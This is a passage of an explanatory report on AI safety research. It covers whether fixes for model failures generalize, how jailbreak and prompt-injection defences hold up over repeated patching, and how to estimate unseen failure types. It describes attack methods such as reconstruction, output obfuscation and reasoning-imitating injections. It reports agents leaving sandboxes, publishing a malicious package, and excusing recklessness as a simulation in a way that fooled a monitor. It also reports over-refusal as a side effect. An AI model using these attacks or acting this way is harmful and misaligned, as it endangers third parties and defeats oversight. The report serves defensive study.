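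Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which agents could see only one test. On prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the test the agents were trying to improve. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model became slightly worse. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different test. All three teams improved on their own test, but the average change on the tests they had not seen was close to zero. A fix can therefore fail on other examples of the same failure. Requiring progress on several different tests at once gave better results in the main study.

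Higher scores on the visible tests also eventually brought little or no further gain in safety. The researchers ranked the agents' methods by visible score and, for each of two failures, audited four from different points in the ranking. On a scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 8.7 for prompt injection, a mid-ranked method 2.5, and the top-ranked method 2.1. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the mid-ranked one. With so few audits, these results are suggestive at most. If the pattern holds more generally, a team should stop refining its defence against known variants well before its own tests show a perfect score.

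For seven of the ten failures, the number of examples a method used had almost no relation to its score. The agents had not varied the number of examples alone, so adding data to a given method might still have helped. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, agents that could only train on example answers closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Agents that could also train the model to answer under pressure as it would have answered without pressure closed 18.7%. The experiment included one run of each kind, on one small model.

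The main experiments trained against one failure at a time and did not measure the other nine, so they can't show whether repairing one failure, such as deception, reduces or worsens another, such as reward hacking. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used between 830 and 1,330 requests for training, all of which a model refused when they were plain but answered when they were disguised. Chen and colleagues cite later work in which consistency training reinforced misaligned tendencies that a model already had. That seems a natural risk of using a model's own behaviour as the standard, because its answers to plain requests may also be bad.

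To check for such conflicts, the researchers had agents try to fix ten failures at once in two larger models. Many of the resulting versions improved on all ten, including 141 of the 227 versions of the 72-billion-parameter model, so reducing one failure didn't have to make another worse. But because the agents were trying to fix all ten, this isn't evidence that training against one would have helped with the rest.

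Refusing too many requests can make a model's protection look broader than it is. In these runs, the researchers rejected 73 versions of the smaller of the two models for side effects, and 69 of those refused too many harmless requests. Some of the rejected versions had much higher safety scores than the best one that passed. A model that refuses almost everything will resist jailbreaks nobody has thought of yet, so a claim that a fix protects against unseen failures means little without a test on harmless requests.

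Other side effects may have gone unnoticed. The repaired models scored lower at following instructions in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them, but the check for lost abilities was too imprecise to reject them. Anthropic adds that the ten failures were narrow compared with those that matter in its products, and gives political bias as an example of a failure the study did not measure.

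### Varied jailbreaks

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of the number and variety of training examples more often for jailbreaks than for any other failure. The altered attacks in Peng and colleagues' tests were based on strategies the guard had trained on. Other studies have used attacks less similar to those in training.

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, searched logs of real chatbot conversations and found about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics, which they grouped into about 5,700 clusters. They combined several tactics at a time to produce WildJailbreak, a public training set of 262,000 examples, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different parts of it. The table gives the attack success rate on plain harmful requests, on new jailbreaks made the same way as the training data, and on "Do Anything Now" prompts, an independent collection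 of jailbreaks.

| Safety data added | Plain requests | New WildJailbreak attacks | "Do Anything Now" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Jailbreaks only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

Training the model to refuse plain harmful requests gave little protection against disguised ones. Training on jailbreaks gave more protection against plain requests, but the model still answered a fifth of them. When trained on both, the model was several times more vulnerable to the independent jailbreaks than to new ones from WildJailbreak, which suggests that testing on material from the same source as the training data overstates the protection. Each of these training datasets also included harmless requests. When trained on harmful jailbreaks alone, the model refused 54.8% of harmless prompts that looked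 like jailbreaks.

Jiang and colleagues found that 2,000 examples made a clear difference, but that the best results required up to 60,000. A larger sample from their collection also contains more tactics, so this doesn't show whether the improvement came from the number of examples or the variety of tactics.

*TRIDENT* (2025) comes closer to separating them. It disguises one set of harmful requests by putting them in the past tense, by hiding them in a task to complete (the ReNeLLM strategy), or by using a mixture of many tactics. Llama-3.1-8B was safest after training on the mixture, including on a test that asked it to adopt a persona, a tactic missing from both single-tactic sets. The paper attributes the protection against unfamiliar tactics to their similarity to familiar ones. If that is right, variety helps by making it more likely that some training example resembles the next attack,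 and a tactic unlike any in the training set would still get through.

How a model learns to handle each example may matter more than the number or variety of examples. The method in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) teaches a model to draft an answer and check whether it is safe before replying. A model trained this way on 63,000 WildJailbreak examples resisted several kinds of attack better than one trained in the usual way on all 262,000. Adding three more kinds of jailbreak to the 63,000 examples improved its resistance to two attack methods that were not in training, TAP and ReNeLLM. TAP works much like PAIR, one of the three kinds added, so ReNeLLM is the better test of whether the training protects against new kinds of attack.

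The same paper reports strong results from only 500 examples. It tested models trained on these smaller sets against three attack methods, but the training data included two of them, PAIR and PAP. Only the third, DeepInception, was new to the models.

Prompt-injection detectors show a similar benefit from variety. *GuardNet* (2026) trained small detectors, the first of which did well on its own data but had an F1 score of only 0.46 on an unfamiliar dataset. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. *GuardNet* then added datasets with more languages, more attack techniques and subtler injections. With this broader data, a stronger version of a standard technique against memorizing the training set raised the score by just 0.048, while removing some of the sources lowered it by about 0.16. Removing sources also left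 fewer training examples, which may explain some of that drop.

Newer evidence suggests that the benefit of different safety data can be limited to certain attacks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined which prompts succeeded against each model. Changing the safety data altered the list of successful prompts more than repeating the training with the same data did. Nearly all of that difference came from WildJailbreak prompts, while models with different safety data were vulnerable to much the same human-written jailbreaks. The comparison covers three base models and only two sets of safety data, so other data might have done better.

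Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal state in an attempt to rely less on examples of attacks. Casper and colleagues published their version in 2024 and credit earlier posts by Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger in 2019 and Adam Jermyn in 2022. The more recent jailbreak studies described here mostly went back to examples, and focused on making them more varied or teaching the model to reason about them.

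### Keeping a whole failure type out of training

In all the jailbreak studies, the model has to recognize that a request is harmful, however an attacker disguises it. This shared task makes protection against one jailbreak more likely to carry over to others. Deleting tests and inventing security scans may have no such element in common.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests whether training a guard model on one failure helps it catch others. It trains each guard on a standard set of examples plus examples of one additional failure, then measures how often the guard catches the other failures. It also compares a guard trained on every additional failure except the one it is tested on with several guards that were each trained on a single additional failure.

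Training on a wider range of failures consistently helped guards catch scheming, where a model secretly works against the people overseeing it. For other failures, it either made no difference or made detection worse. This pattern held across model families and sizes, and the paper concludes that more varied training data does not reliably improve detection of unfamiliar failures.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the jailbreak studies, which tested a different kind of variety. Mixing jailbreak tactics varies how one failure is disguised, whereas these guards had to generalize from one type of failure to another. Detection of scheming may have improved because scheming shares features, such as concealment, with several of the other failures, though the results don't establish this. The results also may not apply to training the model itself. A guard learns to recognize bad behaviour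 in a transcript, while training the model might change a tendency behind several kinds of bad behaviour. Nobody has yet run an equally direct test on models, with whole failure types defined in advance and kept out of training.

### When to expect a fix to carry over

Training on variants of one failure seems most likely to protect against other failures when they share a cause. The jailbreak results fit this, as does the finding that varied data did not help guards with most unfamiliar types. Unfortunately, a team usually learns that two failures share a cause only after seeing one fix work on both.

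A developer has more control over the settings and responses used in training. The evidence fairly consistently supports varying the settings. Models trained on chat have misbehaved once they were given tools, and some methods improved only the one test their designers were watching. Responses that explain why an action is right have produced the largest gains, but almost all of that evidence concerns self-preservation and similar dilemmas in honeypots, and much of it comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. It is unknown whether explanations would help as much with mundane failures such as deleting tests.

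The team with the coding agent could test this with a small experiment. It would collect cases where the agent deleted tests, drawn from sessions with different tools and instructions, and train the agent on corrected responses explaining that a passing test suite is worthless if it hides a bug. It would keep every example of an invented security scan out of training. Invented scans are too rare in ordinary use to show a difference, so the team would need tasks that provoke them, such as a request for a scan with a tool that doesn't work. If the retrained agent invented fewer scans and was still willing to delete obsolete tests, the two failures would probably have a common cause, and the team could justify more hours on variants. Until it has such a result, the team would be safer planning its budget as if a fix did nothing for failure types it has not seen.

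## What repeated patching shows in jailbreak and prompt-injection defence

Researchers usually test whether a fix carries over to other cases only once, soon after training. Attackers test it for much longer, because when one way past a model's safeguards is blocked, they look for another. Developers who defend against jailbreaks and prompt injections have now been through several cycles of fixing one failure before testers or attackers find the next. Work on known attacks makes lasting progress if each cycle leaves the system harder to break. But if attackers can just switch to another weakness that is as easy to exploit, a developer could patch for years without making the system safer, and would do better to look for types of attack it hasn't seen.

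Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attackers can defeat most published defences by adapting to them. But getting past the safeguards on some commercial models now takes experts hours instead of minutes.

### The cost of finding the next failure

A patched attack usually stops working, so the success rate of old attacks is a poor measure of how hard it is to find a new one. Suppose a coding agent has ten separate weaknesses to prompt injection, and a tester working by trial and error would find each one in ten hours on average. While all ten are open, the tester needs about an hour to find one of them. The team patches it, and the success rate of that attack falls from 100% to zero. But nine weaknesses remain, and the tester finds the next in about 67 minutes. After five patches the search takes two hours, and after nine it takes ten hours.

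If the agent instead has 10,000 weaknesses, each a thousand times harder to find, the first search again takes about an hour, but nine patches lengthen the next search by only three seconds. The patched attacks fail completely in both cases. The results differ only in how much effort it takes to find a new working attack after the fix.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, measured how many minutes attackers needed to make a system fail. The system added a sentence to a short piece of fan fiction, and it failed if that sentence described a character being injured. A language model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier rejected any it flagged as describing an injury.

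The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and trained it on the results. First, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. GPT-3 then paraphrased these, producing 12,500 more training examples from about 1,500, an early form of proliferation. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. The table shows the average time they needed to find one failure.

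| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Ordinary testing would have missed this improvement. The original and final classifiers each let through 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a fresh sample of about 100,000 passages. When failures are this rare, it is hard to tell a good classifier from a better one using random samples, so Ziegler and colleagues proposed measuring how hard it is to find a new failure.

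They also checked whether training had created new weaknesses. The final classifier resisted most of the attacks that contractors had written against earlier versions. But attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on those earlier versions, so most of its remaining failures had been there from the start. In this case, the patches removed some of the failures that were easier to find and left harder ones, rather than replacing old failures with new ones.

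The gain was modest, however, and an attacker could cancel most of it. An attacker who acquired the tool while the defender was training the classifier would have needed 20 minutes to find a failure without the tool before training, and 26 minutes with it afterwards. The time needed also depends on who is searching. Contractors attacking the final classifier tended to submit borderline cases, such as a passage that only implied a death. The researchers used the same tool with different tactics and still found blatant injuries that the classifier missed.

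### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) provides similar measurements for commercial systems. The institute, a government body, asks experts to attack models and often works with the companies that make them. By December 2025, its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

The time an expert needed to get past a model's safeguards had risen roughly 40-fold, though. For one model, an expert took 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness, and the attack worked on 98% of harmful biological requests. For another model, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack, which worked on 89%.

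The AI Security Institute doesn't name the two models or say whether the same company made them, so the comparison doesn't track one system over time. It credits such progress to safety training, real-time monitoring, and greater efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Only the last is patching in the usual sense, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

The ten minutes and the seven hours also measure different kinds of work. The first expert was quick because someone else had already discovered the weakness and made it public. Once an attack has been discovered, others can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The difficulty of rediscovering an attack therefore protects a system only if attacks stop working soon after they spread, which is what rapid response is meant to achieve.

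Protection was also very uneven. The institute compared the expert time needed for a universal jailbreak in three pairs of cases.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of request to one model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Two providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
| Open and closed models | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

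The top row is the most relevant to the choice between variants and new types. A developer can make one category of harmful output much harder to elicit while leaving another nearly as exposed as before. Some safeguards, such as an extra monitoring model, may cover only one category. The testers also found that protection varied within a category, and that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

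The patch-and-rediscover cycle mostly doesn't apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't repair copies already on other people's computers, and users can switch off any separate guard.

Protection does not improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks. The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. In 2026, FAR.AI's tests of four leading models showed similarly uneven resistance.

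The institute's summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that a model that answers may not pose real danger, because its answers could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. The institute also expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

### One defence through several rounds

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a longer public record than most defences. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution. This is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. A language model wrote requests and answers for each subject, and the researchers made more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques. They trained one classifier to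 check the user's input and another to check the model's output as it was generated, so that the second could stop an answer midway.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their reports got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report at first seemed to have done so, but it had exploited a fault that more training on jailbreaks would not have fixed. The surrounding software could send up to 128 more tokens after the guard had raised the alarm.

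According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. An improved version did well in an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the jailbreak success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

Anthropic also ran a week-long public test in February 2025. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounty programmes, reports more than 300,000 chats from 339 participants in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams won bounties, including one that passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. The private and public tests used different questions and rewards, so comparing them can't show whether the guards had become easier to break. But the public result shows that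 a universal jailbreak could still get past guards that blocked 95% of a stored set of attacks.

In May 2025 Anthropic moved its private testers to a new programme that tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

By January 2026 Anthropic had identified two classes of attack that got past its first generation of classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call them reconstruction and output obfuscation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put them together. In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without seeing the question.

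Sharma and colleagues had anticipated part of this and trained the input guard to block requests that set up a code between the user and the model. Attackers still found versions that it missed, so training on examples of this attack type had not been enough to block every version.

Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", a guard that checks the answer together with the question, which makes a coded answer much easier to recognise. It also helps against reconstruction, because the scattered pieces often come together once the model starts to answer. The researchers let an ordinary input guard continue to process the text while the model replied, without training it specially for this job. The improvement therefore came from a design change that dealt with a whole type of attack, although the new guard was also a larger model than the old output guard.

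Two later systems kept this design but needed less compute. Both check all traffic with a light first stage, which passes anything suspicious to a stronger guard. In the version Anthropic built for commercial use, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In the table, a vulnerability is high-risk if one attack answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

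| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Commercial system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The counts are small. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on the commercial system, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is harder to explain by chance. The bounty rules, the questions and the protected models also changed between some of the tests.

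The time taken to find attacks shows a less clear trend. On the first-generation system, testers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. The only such jailbreak they found on the first exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours on the two-stage system, and the only one found on the commercial system took 30. But testers spent about 1,736 hours on the commercial system without finding another high-risk vulnerability, so counting only the hours behind successful attacks understates the effort required.

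No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. An unclaimed bounty may therefore reflect the limits of the testers.

Some changes over these rounds covered more attacks than others. Adding known jailbreak techniques to the training data mainly helps against those techniques and similar attacks, and fixing the software fault closed a single vulnerability. The exchange classifier weakened every attack that relied on separating the question from the answer. The probe, which was not a response to any particular attack, tends to make different mistakes from a separate guard, so combining the two catches attacks that either would miss alone. This kind of protection could also help against undiscovered types of attack, though Cunningham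 and colleagues tested it only on existing jailbreaks.

An attacker who gets past the defences may receive worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the disguises on difficult science questions, where Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the large difference between the two scores suggests that someone could design another disguise that lowers the score less.

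### Automated search and repair

Developers can also use computing time instead of expert hours for the search. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf.

OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model drafts an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would react, and the attacking model revises the draft, often several times. When the attacking model finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for ways to improve the surrounding safeguards. In one attack, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. A new class of attacks found this way prompted a security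 update in December 2025.

The loop combines search with work on variants, since OpenAI looks for a new class of attack and then trains on variants of it. OpenAI also has an advantage over outsiders because its attacking model can read the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI says some of the strategies had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. But the post gives no figures for how much harder the agent became to attack. OpenAI also expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

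Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) scaled up this approach in *GPT-Red* and published measurements. GPT-Red is an OpenAI model that learns to attack other models while they learn to resist it. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and the researchers describe it as the largest safety training run on record.

In each round, the training software picks a task and a defending model. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address, and one place to write, such as a search result. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that would require access a real attacker wouldn't have. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's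 task. Both models learn from the result.

This method repeats the cycle of patching and rediscovery thousands of times faster than a bounty programme does. In a smaller experiment with the same method, the attacker's success rate rose each time it found a new approach and fell as the defender learned to resist. The attacker started with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later found subtler attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. Meanwhile, the defender's resistance to attacks from outside its training rose almost steadily, so it was not just exchanging one weakness for another.

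The same experiment compared this attacker with attackers that did not learn. Defenders improved faster and ended up more robust when the attacker kept learning. A fixed attacker can supply any number of variants, but they are of little use once the defender has learned to handle them.

However, an attacker that learns can still settle on a narrow class of attacks, as it often did in early runs with only one defender. Wallace and colleagues fixed this by training it against many defenders, especially ones that were good at resisting different types of attack. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

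Beutel and colleagues had instead rewarded their attacker for writing attacks that differed in style, and it learned to add meaningless text. Against a varied set of defenders, attacks have to differ in ways that help them succeed. But Wallace and colleagues rely largely on reading GPT-Red's attacks to claim that they are varied, and do not count how many types it found.

In scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 far more often than human red-teamers had. It also attacked a real vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

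OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of a collection of these attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each area of use and the whole area of coding agents.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
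| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| Stored attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

GPT-5.6 therefore looks nearly secure on some tests and quite vulnerable on others. The lowest results come from attacks OpenAI chose for their strength or from unfamiliar tasks. They also include some grading errors and ambiguous cases, so even a perfect model might not score 100%. All the held-out sets involve prompt injection, so they test held-out variants of one broad failure.

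Only GPT-Red's new attacks in the competition's scenarios come close to measuring how hard it is to find a working attack again after a patch, because GPT-Red could study each model and adapt. Its success rate fell with each successive model from GPT-5.3 onwards. The other tests replay stored attacks. People wrote the competition attacks against older models, for example, so GPT-5.6's perfect score against them doesn't show how the same people would do after a week with GPT-5.6.

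OpenAI also tested its own model, GPT-5.6, with GPT-Red, the attacker that had helped to train it, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses, and that it has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images, and attacks spread over several messages. On the other hand, the test left out the safeguards around OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would probably do worse than GPT-Red did.

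### Rising cost and continued success

The effort needed to find a failure doubled in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, and the rate of serious finds against Anthropic's safeguards fell by more than half. This is good evidence that defensive work can accumulate. If patches only moved the weakness elsewhere, attackers should have found the next failure about as easily as the last.

This evidence supports patching in general more than it supports collecting variants. Only Ziegler and colleagues' result comes mainly from training on more examples, and it is the smallest of the large changes in how much effort an attack takes. Anthropic made its clearest improvement by redesigning the guard after testers found two new classes of attack. OpenAI got better defenders by training them against an attacker that kept finding new approaches. In both cases, the search for new types made the later repairs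 more valuable.

Experts still find ways into systems that block nearly every previously recorded attack, which more directly supports searching for new failure types. The AI Security Institute's testers needed only ten minutes to move from a well-defended category to a weakly defended one. A developer that kept refining its biological safeguards would not close that gap or stop attackers from moving to another company's model.

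The value of making a jailbreak take longer depends on who wants to break the system. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a model, and 900 of them would give up within an hour, 95 within a day and 5 only after several weeks. Raising the time a jailbreak takes from ten minutes to seven hours stops most of the 900 but none of the 5. This is a great success against a harm that grows with the number of users, such as routine fraud, but the 5 matter most when one person could cause the harm. If any of the 5 publishes the attack, the other 995 can use it until the developer responds.

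Delay can still be useful in the serious cases. The AI Security Institute points out that strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and other defenders time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. But the delay may shrink as attackers automate their own search. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, already did about as well as human red-teamers in the competition that OpenAI used when given a single attempt per scenario. A defence that takes an expert seven hours to break today could take much less time next year, even if nobody finds a new idea.

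A team can learn more from each patch by recording how much effort the next successful attack took and whether it was a variant of the last one. Suppose the team with the coding agent trains it to ignore instructions planted in a project's documentation. If a tester gets through an hour later with the same trick in a code comment, the fix was too narrow, and the team should train against instructions planted in more places or change what information its guard receives. If the tester needs a week and gets through with an unrelated attack, the patch worked, and the team should spend its next hours looking for other unfamiliar types of attack.

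## How many failure types remain unseen, and how search finds them

A team looking for new types of failure needs some idea of how many are left to find. If almost every failure it sees belongs to a recorded type, more searching of the same kind will find few new types. If new types keep turning up, the record is far from complete.

The missing mass is the probability that the next failure found will be of a type not yet seen. A team can't measure it directly, because it depends on failures nobody has observed, but can estimate it well from the number of types seen exactly once.

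### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the team draws 400 failures at random from ordinary sessions with its coding agent and sorts them into types. Most belong to types that turn up repeatedly, such as deleted tests, but 22 types turn up only once. Now take any one of the 400 failures and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been new to the team only if none of the other 399 shared its type, which is true of exactly 22 failures. A failure picked at random from the 400 therefore had a 5.5% chance of being new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

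Missing mass ≈ types seen once / all failures found = 22 / 400 = 5.5%

Probability theory gives the same result. Let pᵢ be the share of all failures that belong to type i. The chance that n random failures all miss this type is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass after n failures is:

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The chance that type i turns up exactly once is n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, and dividing by n gives:

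Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only in the exponent, so the estimate strictly gives the missing mass after 399 failures instead of 400, which makes almost no difference. The team can use the estimate without knowing how many types exist or how common each one is.

The 5.5% is a share of failures, not of sessions. If the agent fails once in 1,000 sessions, unseen types cause about one failure in 18,000 sessions. At 5.5%, the team would have to collect about 18 more random failures to find the next new type, which would take about nine hours if each one takes half an hour to find and sort. In the expected-harm formula, N is the number of new types the team expects to find in an hour, which here is about 0.11.

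The estimate is rough because it is based on only 22 types. If four other types appeared exactly twice, the true missing mass could be anywhere from about 3% to 8% through chance alone.

The missing mass also doesn't show how many types are missing. The 5.5% could come from about 55 types that each cause one failure in 1,000, or from about 5,500 types that each cause one in 100,000. The number of types seen exactly twice can help distinguish these cases, because it would be about four in the first and almost zero in the second. The second case is Koopman's heavy tail, in which fixing the next ten types would barely reduce failures.

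### When the estimate misleads

The calculation assumes that the 400 failures are a random sample, and testers rarely produce one. A tester who finds a trick that works tends to use it again. If testers added 600 more cases of deleted tests to the 400 failures, the estimate would fall from 5.5% to 2.2%, although the team would have learned nothing about other types. A bounty that pays only for new discoveries pushes the estimate towards 100%, because nobody reports repeats and nearly every type appears once. The team should therefore make the estimate from a separate random sample of ordinary sessions and leave out the failures its testers went looking for.

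Even with a random sample, the estimate includes only failures that the team can recognise, so it leaves out invented security scans if nobody checks for them. It also leaves out failures in situations that no user has yet put the agent in.

The next failures must also come from the same mix as the last ones, but that mix changes once the team fixes what it has found. If the team fixed every known type perfectly, the next failure would have to be of a new type. Attackers also change the mix by abandoning methods that no longer work.

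The estimate depends just as much on how the team sorts failures. Suppose 12 of the 22 types seen once are deleted tests, each in a different programming language. A team that counts all deleted tests as one type would have only ten types seen once, and its estimate would be 2.5%. A team that sorted failures more finely might have 80, for an estimate of 20%. A team can compare its estimates from month to month only if it keeps the same sorting rules.

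Finally, the estimate does not account for severity. The unseen 5.5% might be entirely badly named files, or it might include an agent that wipes a customer's database.

### A failure that Anthropic's audits missed

In a 2026 alignment assessment, Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in four cybersecurity incidents. In each incident, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target machine to retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it, and it attacked real systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

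Anthropic blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing a task. Earlier testing had found milder forms of both. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business test, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials by reading the data of running programs. But Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

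Anthropic considers the incidents more severe cases of known types of failure. That is reasonable if we sort failures by the tendency behind them. A team that did so would have recorded the incidents as repeats, and its Good–Turing estimate would not have gone up. But if the team sorted failures by the harm done, an attack on a real company would look very different from price-fixing in a test.

After the incidents, Anthropic built the missing test. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably too high, because the AI agent running the test tries to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model also appeared to believe, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Still,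 a failure that appears in most runs of a test isn't rare. A few runs in the right scenario would probably have revealed it, while thousands more runs of the old tests might have missed it.

A broader search could plausibly have found that scenario, because its elements were not unusual. Anthropic also tested models on software and data tasks that they could not complete without probing the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. A search that made ordinary coding tasks impossible might therefore have exposed the recklessness even if nobody had thought of cybersecurity.

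The training records also contained clues. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Many of these cases came from tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely at the time.

However, even if a broader search had produced this failure, the language model judging the results might have classified it as harmless. Anthropic later ran a similar judge, one of its monitors that reviews transcripts for sabotage and recklessness, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

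The real runs also lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic is only now adapting its audits to include sessions of thousands of turns. It has added the misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests and expects other gaps to remain.

### Three tools for two jobs

Developers now use AI agents to explore for unfamiliar failures and to measure known ones. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the open-source tool, designed for exploration, that Chen and colleagues used in their audits. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario to try. In one scenario, a hospital's AI system finds a memo saying that administrators will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments, and it can also access a file that can switch off the monitoring.

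Another AI agent, the auditor, then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target model calls. If the target refuses to misbehave, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception and self-preservation. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the instructions.

Petri, run with 111 seed instructions on 14 target models, elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. While reading the varied transcripts, the researchers also noticed models reporting their organisations' wrongdoing to outsiders. Follow-up tests with carefully chosen variants helped explain this behaviour by showing that some models reported even plainly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

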